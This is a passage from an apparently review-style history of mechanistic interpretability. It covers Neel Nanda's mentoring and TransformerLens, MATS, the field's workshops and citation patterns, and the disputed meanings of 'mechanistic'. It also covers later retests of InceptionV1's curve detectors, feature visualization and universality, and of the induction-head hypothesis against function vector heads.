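Much of the teaching came from Neel Nanda, who co-wrote both transformer papers. In *About Neel Nanda*, Nanda describes working under Olah at Anthropic, then independently, and then leading Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, with the main goal of reducing existential risk from AI. The video *A Walkthrough of In-Context Learning and Induction Heads* shows Nanda and Charles Frye reading through the induction-head paper for people who have not read it. The reading list *An Extremely Opinionated Annotated List of My Favourite Mechanistic Interpretability Papers v2* marks which parts of each paper newcomers should study and which they should skim. Other guides include "Concrete Steps to Get Started in Mechanistic Interpretability" and "200 Concrete Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability".

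Nanda also created TransformerLens, a software library for studying language models. According to the reference site Longterm Wiki, it gives users access to all of a model's activations and lets them intervene through "hooks", small functions that run while the model is computing. To ablate a head, for example, a student can write a hook that replaces the head's output with zeros, run the model on a repeated sequence, and see how much worse its predictions get. The library helped persuade people as well as helping the community grow, because it let people without access to Anthropic's models repeat parts of the work on public ones.

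The main training programme was MATS (ML Alignment & Theory Scholars), which pairs newcomers with experienced mentors for several months. Saphra and Wiegreffe call it a key entry point for people from outside machine learning. In *Neel Nanda MATS applications open due Aug 29*, Nanda says he has mentored 50 junior researchers in three years and supervised more than 30 MATS papers, along with 15 papers at top conferences. In one group of eight scholars, five had little or no previous experience of the subject. According to MATS, a scholar from the summer 2024 programme co-founded Decode Research, which builds interpretability tools.

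Saphra and Wiegreffe note that by 2024, charities linked to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with the resources available, had given millions of dollars in grants for such research. They also mention student societies at elite universities that discussed AI risk and interpretability over free meals. These incentives depended on decisions that had little to do with whether any particular circuit was real. For example, MATS deliberately reduced the share of interpretability in its roughly 80-place winter 2025 programme in favour of evaluations and research on overseeing and controlling AI systems.

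Nanda openly criticized both of the transformer papers he had co-written, which may have kept the people he taught from respecting them too much. Universities soon taught the material too. The Bau Lab at Northeastern University introduces induction heads in a teaching chapter as a step towards understanding in-context learning, and the class files of a Princeton course include the opening Circuits article by Olah and colleagues.

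### Workshops and citations

The movement held its first workshop at a major machine learning conference, ICML, in 2024. The organisers counted more than 140 submitted papers, according to a text that Longterm Wiki reproduces. The second workshop, at NeurIPS in 2025, drew over 600 people, according to *Workshop on Mechanistic Interpretability*, Lee and Arcuschin Moreno's proposal for a third. The third was held at ICML in July 2026, with a programme designed partly around the dispute between "ambitious" and "pragmatic" approaches. Its announcement, *Mech Interp Workshop @ ICML 2026*, invited work at any stage, including papers that the main conference had already accepted, so the number of submissions measures interest better than it measures new results.

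By January 2025, the movement had spread beyond forums. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) had authors from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Harvard, MIT, Northeastern and several small AI safety organisations.

Standard databases capture little of this growth. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in *Unboxing the Black Box*, searched Web of Science for publications that mention both mechanistic interpretability and machine learning. They found only isolated works up to 2022. For 2024 they found 23, about a sixth of the number of papers submitted to a single workshop that year. A search for "interpretable machine learning" gave 960 results for 2024. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka point out that such searches miss blog and forum posts, as well as papers that use the methods without the name. The searches also pick up research in other sciences, where "mechanistic"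 has a long history.

A later author may cite a paper because they used its method, or only to say where an idea came from. The best evidence on this covers language interpretability as a whole. Mosbach, Gautam and colleagues (2024), in *From Insights to Actions*, built a citation graph of 185,384 papers, starting with those from the two main language-processing conferences between 2018 and 2023. Semantic Scholar, a search engine for research papers, had labelled the purpose of each citation. Other papers cited influential interpretability work most often as background, less often for its methods, and least often to compare results. Highly cited papers on other subjects, many of which introduced popular datasets or models, were cited mostly for their methods.

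Interpretability did have some practical value. Mosbach and colleagues also read the titles and abstracts of 456 papers that drew heavily on one of the ten most cited interpretability papers. Of those from outside interpretability, over a third proposed a new method. But of the 50 most cited papers on other subjects, 28 did not draw substantially on any interpretability work. When Mosbach and colleagues surveyed 138 language researchers and practitioners, most thought that progress over the previous five years would have been slower without interpretability, but not impossible. Those who worked on interpretability rated its effect on progress lower than others did.

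The circuits work could be above or below this average, because the graph leaves out conferences such as ICML and NeurIPS, as well as forum posts and Anthropic's articles. Mosbach and colleagues do point to one form of influence, giving Elhage and colleagues' "residual stream" as an example of a new metaphor that helps people think about models. Researchers can use this metaphor without repeating any of the 2021 experiments.

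### Four meanings of "mechanistic"

The name spread even further than the methods. Saphra and Wiegreffe published their history of it in November 2024 at BlackboxNLP, the main workshop of the older language interpretability community. They are participants as well as historians, since Wiegreffe had written one of the 2019 papers on attention weights, but they consulted members of both communities, including Olah and Nanda. They distinguish four meanings of "mechanistic interpretability":

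1. research that finds the causal mechanisms inside a network that lead from its input to its output
2. any research that describes a model's internals
3. any research from the community that grew out of the Circuits thread
4. any research on the interpretability of AI, especially of language models

The first two meanings concern what researchers do, and the last two concern who they are. The table shows how all four apply to some typical pieces of work.

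| Work | Causal mechanism | Any internals | The new community | Any interpretability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ablating induction heads, 2022 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Removing heads from a translation model, 2019 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| A probe for parts of speech, 2017 | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| The same kind of probe in a 2023 forum post | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A saliency map over the input pixels, 2015 | No | No | No | Yes |

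The second row shows why the older community objected to the third meaning, which excludes causal work on attention heads because of its authors' background. The fourth row shows why the word stopped being informative, since the same method changes category depending on who uses it. In practice the boundaries were even less consistent. In a popular 2022 guide, Nanda counted activation patching, which copies activations from one run of a model into another, as mechanistic, but not the paper that Nanda credited with introducing it. Nanda wrote that the field "feels distinct" and pointed to its culture and research taste. Jacob Andreas, a language researcher at MIT, suspected in 2024 that the distinction mainly reflected authors' social networks.

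Some researchers have since proposed a stricter version of the first meaning that requires an explanation to trace the whole causal path from input to output. Even induction heads would not meet this requirement. Saphra and Wiegreffe note that a full explanation of how a model continues "ABABA" would have to cover how it recognises a repeating pattern of two tokens, and how it gets from attending to an earlier B to predicting one.

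Olah had coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" to distinguish work on circuits from saliency maps, but by 2024 the community was using gradient-based attribution again. The organisers of the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop (2025) welcomed any work that helped to use a network's internal states to understand it, and took "an expansive view" of what that could include. By then, people who meant the original programme of reverse-engineering often had to say "ambitious mechanistic interpretability".

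### Complaints of rediscovery

The two communities came into conflict in 2023, when the newcomers began to publish at academic conferences. Language researchers complained on social media that the newcomers were reinventing old tools. Yonatan Belinkov, a founder of BlackboxNLP, wrote that one paper ignored a large body of work from the previous five years, and Andreas joked about "that time of the year when we reinvent probing again". Saphra and Wiegreffe largely agree. They write that the mechanistic approach was new and important in computer vision, but that in language it continued the work of an existing field. They also see the newcomers repeating old debates, such as whether correlations are enough and whether to study simple features or complex subnetworks.

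Belinkov's complaint was about a 2023 paper on controlling models through their internal representations, and Andreas's was about probes, which the Circuits thread had not used. Since neither complaint was about the two founding results, the charge of rediscovery is stronger against the wider movement than against them.

Saphra and Wiegreffe also credit the newcomers for interpretability's new popularity, and warn their colleagues not to take the newcomers' energy and the opportunities they brought for granted. Many language researchers adopted the label "mechanistic" themselves, partly because it attracted students and funders, according to Saphra and Wiegreffe. Belinkov invited the newcomers to submit to language conferences, and BlackboxNLP held a panel with them in 2023. At the panel, Nanda conceded that the newcomers were engaging more with academia but not with the specialised language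 venues. One deterrent had been the language conferences' restrictions on preprints, which they later lifted.

### Earlier studies of attention heads

Language researchers had catalogued attention heads well before Anthropic did. In 2019, Clark and colleagues found heads in BERT that followed grammatical relations, and others that attended to a fixed position, such as the previous token. Voita and colleagues found similarly specialised heads in a translation model. They could remove 38 of the encoder's 48 heads with little loss of quality, and their method removed the specialised heads last. Kovaleva and colleagues reported that a few attention patterns recurred across BERT's heads. Together, these papers described previous-token heads and recurring attention patterns, and reported experiments that removed heads, but few people regard them as founding works of mechanistic interpretability.

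Novelty explains some of the difference. Saphra and Wiegreffe credit the induction-head work with moving from individual heads that behave predictably to the interaction between pairs of heads. Each pair carries out an algorithm that works on random tokens, which studying heads one at a time would not reveal. The subject also mattered, because the 2019 studies mostly linked heads to grammar, while Olsson and colleagues linked them to in-context learning, which GPT-3 had recently made famous and nobody could explain. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, the discoveries also excited established language researchers, who had no social reason to be impressed.

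Older ideas also spread once they came from the new community, which novelty doesn't explain. Language researchers had been interested in sparse representations since at least 2018, but after Anthropic published a paper on sparse autoencoders in 2023, about ten follow-ups appeared within a year or so.

The prestige of the venue was not decisive. The 2019 papers appeared at leading language conferences and at BlackboxNLP, one of the field's most popular workshops, but they did less well than the induction-head paper, which appeared on a company's website. The web format may have helped by allowing long explanations and interactive figures. However, the Circuits articles on branch specialization and weight banding had the same format, the same journal and many of the same authors as *Zoom In*, and they never gained comparable standing. This suggests that neither the format nor belonging to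 the right community was enough.

Community is still the best explanation for why researchers date the field from 2020 and 2021. Saphra and Wiegreffe observe that popular tutorials often begin their account of language models in 2021 or 2022, so newcomers who follow them may never hear of Clark, Voita or Kovaleva, even if nobody deliberately slighted the earlier work. *How Does Research Evolve?* (2026), a study of citations between 2015 and 2024, found that researchers in language, vision and machine learning each cite their own community 2.1 to 2.7 times as often as they would by chance. Language and vision were the most isolated from each other, and Olah's group moved from vision to language in 2021.

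It is hard to say how large the field would have become without the Circuits Thread and the induction heads paper, because interest in language models was rising generally at the time. The number of interpretability papers at the two main language conferences grew from 90 in 2020 to 160 in 2023, faster than for any other established topic that Mosbach and colleagues compared. The new community published elsewhere, so some of the interest in interpretability must have arisen independently of it.

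## Retests of the vision findings, 2021–2026

Most of the new community worked on language models, and researchers outside it, including neuroscientists and human perception researchers, ran many of the later tests of the vision findings. Their experiments mainly concern two of the 2020 claims: that networks consist of understandable features, and that the same features recur in different networks.

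### The missing curve detectors

The ten curve detectors in layer 3b left gaps between their preferred orientations. Olah and colleagues had allowed a feature to be a combination of neurons, so the missing orientations might have been spread over several neurons. Liv Gorton looked for them in 2024 with sparse autoencoders, small networks that express a layer's activations as a combination of a few features from a large learned set. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* covers the five early layers that the 2020 catalogue had sorted by neuron. In layer 3b, Gorton studied the branch that contains the curve detectors, using an autoencoder with eight times as many features as the branch has neurons.

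Gorton then repeated the test with drawn curves. Some of the learned features closely matched known curve detectors, while others responded to curves at orientations that no single neuron covered. This supports the third of the seven arguments, which relied on drawings. It also strengthens the fourth, that the detectors form one family spanning all orientations, because the learned features fill several of the gaps.

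The autoencoder also split up some neurons that respond to more than one thing. Neuron 3b:359 responds to curves in two very different orientations, and the autoencoder separated it mainly into a detector for each orientation and a third feature that still responded to both. Gorton suspected that the third feature was a fault of the method and trained two more autoencoders with a stronger penalty on activity. As the penalty rose, the double feature weakened and the two single ones grew stronger. An autoencoder can separate the two orientations only if other neurons in the layer respond differently to them, so the layer contains the distinction. Gorton did not trace the weights that would show whether later layers use it. The paper calls itself a very early report and offers examples rather than a systematic survey.

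The autoencoder method also leaves open how many curve detectors there are. The user chooses the number of features in advance, and too large a number may split one real feature into several. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023*, to which Olah contributed, raised this problem and acknowledged that "we don't really know what a 'feature' is." Curves are especially awkward because their orientation varies continuously. A network could represent orientation with two neurons, one for the sine of the angle and one for the cosine, but InceptionV1 uses about ten, each covering a range of angles. In a toy model with features arranged around a circle, the team saw signs that networks tend to divide a continuum into separate units, and suggested that such units may be what people mean by features, though it called these results extremely preliminary. If the suggestion is right, a larger autoencoder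 might find twenty curve detectors where a smaller one finds twelve, and neither would be wrong.

### How far to trust feature visualization

The first argument for curve detectors was that a search for the image that most activates them always produces a curve. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) challenged this search method in *Don't trust your eyes*.

They began by building a network that deceives it. Take a unit F that responds to feathers, a unit D that responds to donuts, and a classifier E that outputs 1 for a photograph and 0 for the artificial images that arise during the search. With a large constant k, one can connect them as follows:

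B = ReLU(D − k·E)
C = ReLU(F − k·(1 − E))
A = B + C

Suppose k is 100 and a photograph of a feather gives F = 8 and D = 0. Then B is 0 and C is 8, so A responds to the feather. During the search E is 0, so C is 0 and A equals D, and the search produces a picture of a donut. When Geirhos and colleagues gave every unit in InceptionV1's last layer a false picture in this way, the network's accuracy fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. This result matters to anyone auditing a model that its maker may have tampered with, but it gives no reason to think that the published InceptionV1 contains such a circuit.

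The second test used the unmodified network. If a visualization of the "cat" unit shows the features the network detects in cats, it should activate roughly the same neurons as photographs of cats do. Geirhos and colleagues measured this similarity layer by layer, on a scale where 1 is the similarity between two photographs of the same class and 0 is the similarity between photographs of different classes. The score was close to 0 through the first two thirds of the layers and rose only in the last third. They concluded that feature visualization does not explain how networks process natural images.

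This conclusion is stronger for the units they tested than for curve detectors. They chose the last layer because it is known what its units should respond to. But an image made to excite one of these units must pass through the whole network, while a curve detector is only a few layers from the input. Cammarata and colleagues had also broken down 3b:379's response to photographs by the neurons that caused it, which checks the path that real images take. The claim about the dog-head neuron is more vulnerable, because Olah had relied on the neuron's visualization to argue that it detects a head and not just fur.

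The third challenge is a mathematical limit on feature visualization, which searches for the input that maximizes a function but reveals little about the function's other values. For instance, a neuron might respond with 10 to a perfect curve and 9 to a bicycle spoke, and the search would find only the curve. Geirhos and colleagues proved that, for neural networks in general, knowing which inputs produce the highest and lowest responses does not guarantee even a correct guess about which extreme the response to a new image will be closer to. They recommended using the method to explore rather than to confirm, and always with other evidence, which is largely how Olah's group had used it. The first argument, from feature visualization, therefore still offers some evidence of what a neuron detects, but weaker evidence than it seemed to offer in 2020.

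Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, tested whether such pictures help people predict how a unit will respond. Each participant saw nine images that strongly excite a unit and nine that excite it least, then chose which of two new photographs excited it more. More than 1,900 people gave over 130,000 answers about 767 units in nine models. The largest model had about 13 times as many parameters as InceptionV1, and some of the models were trained on 400 million images instead of about one million.

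None of the newer models was easier to interpret than InceptionV1, and the most recent designs were somewhat harder. Larger models could have been expected to be easier, since they have less need to store several features in each neuron. With photographs as examples, people answered correctly about 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Feature visualizations helped less than photographs in every model for which the team made them. This affects the first argument directly and the second, which relied on photographs, more mildly.

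The 80% came from the easiest version of the task, in which the two new photographs were the ones that activated the unit most and least in all of ImageNet. When Zimmermann and colleagues chose slightly less extreme photographs for two of the models, accuracy dropped sharply, and with feature visualizations it fell almost to chance. Neither model was InceptionV1, but Cammarata had the same difficulty sorting images that activated 3b:379 only weakly.

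Zimmermann and colleagues acknowledged that their experiment assumes each feature has its own neuron. If networks spread features over several neurons, single neurons should be hard to interpret even when the features are not. The low scores are therefore evidence against reading a network one neuron at a time, as the Circuits thread mostly did, but not against its definition of a feature as a direction.

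### Left-facing and right-facing animals again

Many neurons in the later layers of InceptionV1, where the dog-head circuit lies, have several meanings. *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (Bozoukov, 2025) extended Gorton's approach to five of these layers, using a newer kind of autoencoder that keeps exactly 32 features active at a time. It describes a circuit in which features for left-facing and right-facing animals in layer 4b feed a feature for animal faces in 4c. That feature contributes to more specific ones in 4d, for fluffy white fur and dogs' legs.

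The first step resembles the "unioning over cases" that Olah and colleagues had described, but in learned features instead of hand-picked neurons. It doesn't replicate their circuit, because Bozoukov reports no inhibition between the two directions and used a different method. Bozoukov removed the activity at one position in a layer, found the position in the next layer that changed most, and named the feature that best matched it. This shows that one feature influences another, but not the arrangement of weights that made the original circuit convincing.

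Both autoencoder studies support the thread's article on branch specialization. Gorton found that curve detectors are among the features most concentrated in one branch of 3b, and Bozoukov found animal features concentrated in the corresponding branch of later layers. But many features are spread across branches, and even the most specialized feature in 3b had only about 80% of its weight in one branch.

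### High-low frequency detectors and the mouse

Olah and colleagues had named high-low frequency detectors as a feature that biologists might later find in an animal. The closest match so far comes from the primary visual cortex of mice, where the cortex begins to process what the eyes see. Ding, Tran and colleagues reported it in a 2023 preprint and published the final version in 2026 as *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields*.

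Researchers showed awake mice 5,100 ImageNet photographs while recording thousands of neurons, and trained convolutional networks overnight to predict each neuron's response. They then used the networks to apply feature visualization to the living neurons. For each neuron, they generated the image predicted to excite it most, and 20 images that differed from one another as much as possible but were each predicted to produce at least 85% of that response. The next day, they showed these images to the same neurons. Across 500 neurons in eight mice, the varied images produced 75% of the response to the best image. The images therefore reflected something about the neurons and not just a quirk of the predicting network. Geirhos and colleagues found this kind of check lacking elsewhere.

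For many neurons, the 20 images shared a two-part structure: one part of the neuron's field of view always contained the same pattern, and the other contained a texture that could shift without weakening the response much. New images with this structure worked 86% as well as the original 20, while images made entirely of shifting texture worked only 31% as well. In about three quarters of the neurons, the texture had finer detail than the fixed pattern.

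To find out what such neurons might be for, Ding and colleagues took photographs of birds and replaced each bird and its background with stripes of varying width and direction. The network predicted that 99% of 1,200 neurons would respond more strongly to an image containing the bird's outline than to one filled with a single set of stripes. The stripes on the two sides of the preferred outline differed only in width for 39% of the neurons, only in direction for 22%, and in both for 38%. The researchers did not repeat this part of the experiment in mice.

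Ding and colleagues write that the two-part structure "closely parallels" high-low frequency detectors. Both kinds of neuron respond to fine detail beside coarse detail, and both seem useful for finding the edges of objects. But in *High-Low Frequency Detectors*, both sides of the detector take their input from general texture detectors that mostly ignore orientation, whereas the mouse neurons respond best to one particular pattern on the fixed side. The network also has only fifteen such detectors among the 256 neurons of layer 3a, while a preference for finer detail on one side is typical in the mouse.

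There is also no evidence that the mouse builds these neurons in the same way. Ding and colleagues examined wiring using a dataset that combines recordings with a map of the connections between cells. Among 706 connected pairs, the receiving neuron tended to tolerate more variation in its input than the sending one. This fits the idea that later neurons combine simpler ones, but it does not show whether fine-texture neurons excite one side and coarse-texture neurons the other.

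It is also doubtful that the finding counts as a successful prediction. The study was designed to find out what each neuron tolerates, not to look for high-low frequency detectors, and its authors drew the comparison in their discussion. They were also already familiar with the idea, since Olah and colleagues had thanked one of them, Sophia Sanborn, for discussing links between their work and neuroscience. The abstract of an earlier version, *Bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex* (Ding, Tran and colleagues, 2025), suggested that "universal visual representations" govern both biological and artificial systems. The published abstract omits this, and the discussion says only that the feature may be common to both, which is about as much as the evidence supports.

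### Features shared by many vision models

In *Universal Sparse Autoencoders*, Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues (2025) studied three vision transformers rather than the convolutional networks of the Circuits thread. One had been trained to classify ImageNet photographs, another to match images with text, and the third on images without labels. They trained a single autoencoder on the last layers of all three. At each step, it encoded an image's activations in one model as a few features and was trained to reconstruct the activations of all three models from them. The shared features included curves, animal haunches and the faces of crowds.

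The study found curves again, and it is better evidence than the thread had that features recur across tasks. But the training rewards features that help reconstruct every model, so it tends to favour shared ones. The study also found features that appeared only in the model trained without labels.

Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, avoided this bias by analysing 162 models separately. They gave each model 22,248 photographs of objects, measured how similarly its second-to-last layer represented each pair, and summarized these similarities with 50 dimensions. Each dimension assigns every photograph a weight, so one might give high weights to animals and another to red things. They then matched each model's dimensions with those of every other model and scored the overlap from 0 to 1. If there were equal numbers of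 dog and cat photographs, a dimension that weights dogs and cats equally would score 0.5 against one that weights only dogs, before a correction for chance.

The dimensions' scores, averaged over all other models, ranged from almost 0 to 0.54. Two analyses of the same model typically agreed only to about 0.84, so the most universal dimensions reached about 64% of the practical maximum. Most models had some dimensions that were widely shared and others that were largely unique to them. Architecture, training data, training objective, size and accuracy did not explain which dimensions were shared.

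People who looked at the photographs with the highest weights could not interpret 78% of the least universal dimensions, compared with only 4% of the most universal ones. This is encouraging for anyone who hopes to reuse an explanation in another model. It also reveals a likely bias in the 2020 evidence, because researchers who study the features they can understand will mostly pick ones that recur, and may then conclude that features in general recur.

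Features that do not recur across models may still be important. Mahner and colleagues found almost no correlation between how universal a dimension was and how much it contributed to the model's similarities. Thasarathan and colleagues had found that more universal features were more important, but they measured importance differently and used an autoencoder that favours shared features. If Mahner and colleagues are right, a catalogue of universal features would leave out much of what distinguishes one model from another.

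Models with more universal dimensions were also better at predicting the activity of neurons in a late visual area of macaques, as well as people's judgements of which objects are alike. Together with the mouse study, this makes it less likely that the overlap is an accident of how engineers build networks. However, similarities between whole images are not evidence about individual neurons, let alone the weights between them.

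### What became of the three claims

Retests supported the claim about features, but with an important revision. New tests again found curve detectors, but studying single neurons gave an incomplete account of them, and the thread's preferred way of visualizing a neuron proved less reliable than it had seemed. The evidence supported treating features as directions more than treating them as neurons, although Olah's own team no longer had a satisfactory definition of a feature.

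There is now much better evidence than in 2020 that some features recur across very different models, and something like one of them occurs in mice. This is a weaker form of universality, because many other features seem to belong to a single model. The stronger claim, that the same circuits recur, gained little support. None of the studies by Ding, Thasarathan or Mahner and their colleagues tested whether the same weights connect the same features, so the best evidence for recurring circuits is still the thread's own comparison of high-low frequency detectors in a few convolutional networks.

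After these experiments, the three arguments based on the curve detectors' weights are about as strong as they were in 2021. None of the researchers edited the curve or dog-head circuit to see whether the network would change as predicted, which is the test Olah and colleagues proposed for whether someone understands a circuit.

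## Retests of the induction-head hypothesis, 2022–2026

The hypothesis that Olsson and colleagues published in 2022 combines four claims:

1. Induction heads exist in many different language models.
2. They use the two-head mechanism, in which an induction head relies on a previous-token head.
3. They cause most in-context learning.
4. They form in one sharp transition, and in-context learning appears with them.

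Each claim could be true without the others. For instance, a head might copy repeated text by some other mechanism, or it might form abruptly and still contribute little to in-context learning.

Nobody seriously disputes that induction heads exist. *Reading Without a Reader* (Saldaña Ulloa, 2026) found a head with an induction score of at least 0.87 in each of eight small public models, where a random head would score about 0.01. *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* (Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues, 2026) identified induction heads in Llama, Mistral, Qwen and Gemma models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (Xu, 2026) also found them in a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many subnetworks. Retests have given less support to the other three claims.

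### Early tests, 2022–2024

Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) introduced a way to test explanations of a network. An explanation implies that some activations can be swapped for activations from other texts without changing the network's behaviour. Researchers make these swaps and measure how much of the performance survives. For example, if an induction head's keys carry only the identity of the preceding token, the head should work as before when each key is replaced with one from an unrelated text that has the same preceding token.

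The simple account in *Causal scrubbing results on induction heads* recovered only 35% of the performance. *Causal Scrubbing, 2022*, a summary of the work, lists some of the changes that made the more general account much better. Redwood allowed the head to compare three consecutive tokens instead of one, and changed its assumptions about what information the queries and values depend on.

In 2024, Singh and colleagues studied how induction heads form by training transformers on synthetic data and intervening on the models' computations during training.

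In the same year, Crosbie and Shutova tested few-shot accuracy instead of the token-loss difference used in the 2022 paper. According to *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough* (Sabry and Belz, 2025), Crosbie and Shutova found that removing a small fraction of the strongest induction heads reduced the benefit of examples in the prompt by up to about 32% on abstract pattern tasks, and also reduced it on ordinary language tasks. This seemed to extend the 2022 claim to few-shot learning.

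### Function vector heads

Todd et al. and Hendel et al. had meanwhile found a different mechanism for few-shot learning. If a prompt contains the pairs hot–cold and big–small, certain attention heads, called function vector heads, produce an output that encodes the task, in this case giving the opposite. When researchers add this output, called a function vector, to the model's computation on another prompt, the model gives opposites without any useful examples.

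In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) compared the two kinds of heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. Seven were Pythia models, which come with snapshots saved throughout training. The others were four sizes of GPT-2 and one Llama 2 model. Yin and Steinhardt gave every head two scores.

For the induction score, they drew 50 random tokens r₁ to r₅₀ and repeated them as r′₁ to r′₅₀. If A(x → y) is the attention that the head pays to y when the model processes x, then

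induction score = [A(r′₁ → r₂) + A(r′₂ → r₃) + …] / 50

A head that always gives 80% of its attention to the token after the earlier copy scores 0.8. Yin and Steinhardt averaged each head's score over 1,000 random sequences.

The function vector score takes three steps. They first averaged a head's output over many correct prompts for a task t, which gives a vector ā_t. They then shuffled the answers in the examples, so that the prompt no longer demonstrated the task. Finally, they ran the model on the shuffled prompt p̃ twice, once normally and once with ā_t in place of the head's output, and compared the model's output f for the correct answer y:

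function vector score = f(p̃, with the head's output set to ā_t)[y] − f(p̃)[y]

Suppose a shuffled prompt pairs "hot" with "small" and "big" with "cold", and the model assigns a 4% probability to "down" as the answer to "up". If inserting ā_t raises that probability to 10%, the head's score on that prompt is 0.06. Yin and Steinhardt used 100 prompts per task, each with ten examples.

They also checked that function vectors work in these models. They summed the average outputs of the top 2% of function vector heads and inserted the result about a third of the way through the model. On shuffled prompts, this restored most of the lost accuracy in most models, but it worked poorly in the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model.

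### Ablation with exclusion

The induction score and the function vector score mostly pick out different heads. When Yin and Steinhardt took the top 2% of heads on each score, seven of the 12 models had no head in both groups, and in the other five the overlap was 5–15%. But the scores are correlated. In most models, function vector heads have higher induction scores than about 90–95% of all heads, and induction heads rank similarly high on the function vector score.

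This correlation could mislead anyone who removes induction heads and measures the damage. The largest Pythia model has 1,024 heads, so its top 2% is about 20 heads. An experimenter who removes the 100 strongest induction heads will probably also remove many of the 20 strongest function vector heads, and cannot tell which type of head caused the damage when removed.

Yin and Steinhardt therefore used ablation "with exclusion". They ranked heads by induction score, skipped any that were among the top 2% of function vector heads, and removed the rest in order, up to 20% of all heads. They removed function vector heads in the same way, skipping any that were among the top 2% of induction heads. To remove a head, they replaced its output with its average over the tasks. Other forms of ablation gave similar results. They identified the function vector heads on 26 tasks and measured accuracy on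 19 others.

Without exclusion, removing induction heads reduced few-shot accuracy more than removing random heads did, much as Crosbie and Shutova had found. The more heads Yin and Steinhardt removed, the closer the damage came to that from removing function vector heads. With exclusion, the picture changed:

| Heads removed | Few-shot accuracy | Token-loss difference |
|---|---|---|
| Induction heads that are not function vector heads | Above 1 billion parameters, falls about as little as with random heads | Above 345 million parameters, suffers more than from removing function vector heads |
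| Function vector heads that are not induction heads | Falls substantially, and the gap to induction heads widens with model size | Above 345 million parameters, suffers less than from removing induction heads |

The earlier drop in few-shot accuracy therefore seems to have come mainly from heads with both properties. In the smallest model, with 70 million parameters, the two kinds of heads mattered about equally.

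The comparison slightly favors function vectors. A head gets a high function vector score only if its output helps the model answer few-shot prompts, so removing such heads would be expected to reduce few-shot accuracy, even on new tasks. The induction score measures only where a head attends in meaningless text. The more informative result is therefore that a model with more than a billion parameters can lose many of its induction heads and still learn from examples. Exclusion also leaves in place every head that ranks high on both scores. If some of those heads improve few-shot accuracy through induction, their effect would be attributed to function vectors in this experiment.

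### What remains of the causal claim

Yin and Steinhardt's results contradict the popular reading of the 2022 paper more than its measurements. Olsson and colleagues defined in-context learning by the token-loss difference, and on that measure induction heads still matter more than function vector heads in models above 345 million parameters. But this finding does not extend to few-shot learning, which is what most researchers now mean by in-context learning. Many later papers treated the two as the same.

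Even on the token-loss difference, the advantage of induction heads shrinks as models grow, so the result gives little support for extending the claim to much larger models. Below 160 million parameters, removing either kind of head affected the token-loss difference no more than removing random heads. In 2022, by contrast, induction heads seemed to provide almost all of this difference in small models without MLPs. The small models that Yin and Steinhardt tested have MLPs, which may explain part of the disagreement.

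A replication helps to explain why the two measures disagree. Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026), in *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, trained three models based on a 3-billion-parameter design on the same 100 billion tokens. The first was an ordinary transformer. The second, a "grown" model, started with four layers, and the researchers repeatedly duplicated blocks of layers until it had 36. The third, a "looped" model, ran the same eight layers twice on every pass. In all three, removing function vector heads damaged few-shot performance more than removing induction heads did, while the reverse was true for the token-loss difference.

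Kapl and colleagues also measured the damage at each position in the text. After they removed function vector heads, the loss rose early and then stayed higher by about the same amount. After they removed induction heads, the damage kept growing as the text went on. An invented example shows how these patterns affect the token-loss difference:

| Heads removed | Loss on 50th token | Loss on 500th token | Difference |
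|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.00 | 2.60 | 0.40 |
| Function vector heads | 3.30 | 2.90 | 0.40 |
| Induction heads | 3.05 | 2.80 | 0.25 |

In this example, removing the function vector heads does more harm at both positions, but the harm cancels out in the subtraction. If a model recognizes the kind of text or task within the first few dozen tokens and benefits from this for the rest of the text, the measure does not count that benefit. In the ordinary 3-billion-parameter model, with 9% of heads removed, function vector heads mattered more than induction heads even late in a 4,096-token text.

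When the researchers removed a larger share of heads, the grown and looped models depended more on induction heads than the ordinary one did, on both measures. Late in the text, their induction heads became more important than their function vector heads. The grown model has so many induction heads because Kapl and colleagues copied heads along with their layers when they grew it. Ten of its twelve strongest induction heads descend from two heads in the original four-layer model. The importance of induction heads therefore depends on how engineers build a model as well as on its size. Yin and Steinhardt had already argued that the change with size counts against strong versions of universality, and this difference between models of similar size strengthens their argument.

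### Former induction heads

Yin and Steinhardt also tracked both kinds of heads through the training of the seven Pythia models. Induction heads appeared around step 1,000 of 143,000, or about 2 billion tokens, close to the window Olsson and colleagues had reported. Function vector heads appeared around step 16,000, or about 34 billion tokens, and kept growing stronger until the end of training. They also tend to lie in slightly deeper layers than induction heads.

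Many function vector heads began as induction heads. Early in training, their induction scores were as high as those of heads that remained induction heads. Their induction scores then fell while their function vector scores rose. Yin and Steinhardt found no heads that changed in the opposite direction.

They suggest that induction is simple enough for a model to learn early, and that training later replaces it in these heads with a mechanism that works better on few-shot tasks. Few-shot accuracy also starts to improve around the time induction heads appear and continues to improve long afterwards, as one would expect if induction contributed the first gains and function vectors the later ones. But some function vector heads have low induction scores throughout training, so not all of them start as induction heads.

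Alternatively, these heads may keep doing induction while adding other functions, which would spread their attention and lower their induction scores. Function vectors might then depend on a mixture of induction and something else. Yin and Steinhardt consider this less likely, because removing function vector heads that show little sign of induction still harms few-shot accuracy. A direct test, which they left to future work, would be to suppress induction heads during training and see whether function vector heads still form.

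If the stepping-stone account is right, the 2022 hypothesis still holds as a causal claim about training. Large models may need induction heads to develop few-shot learning, even if they hardly use them for it afterwards.

### Changing the training data

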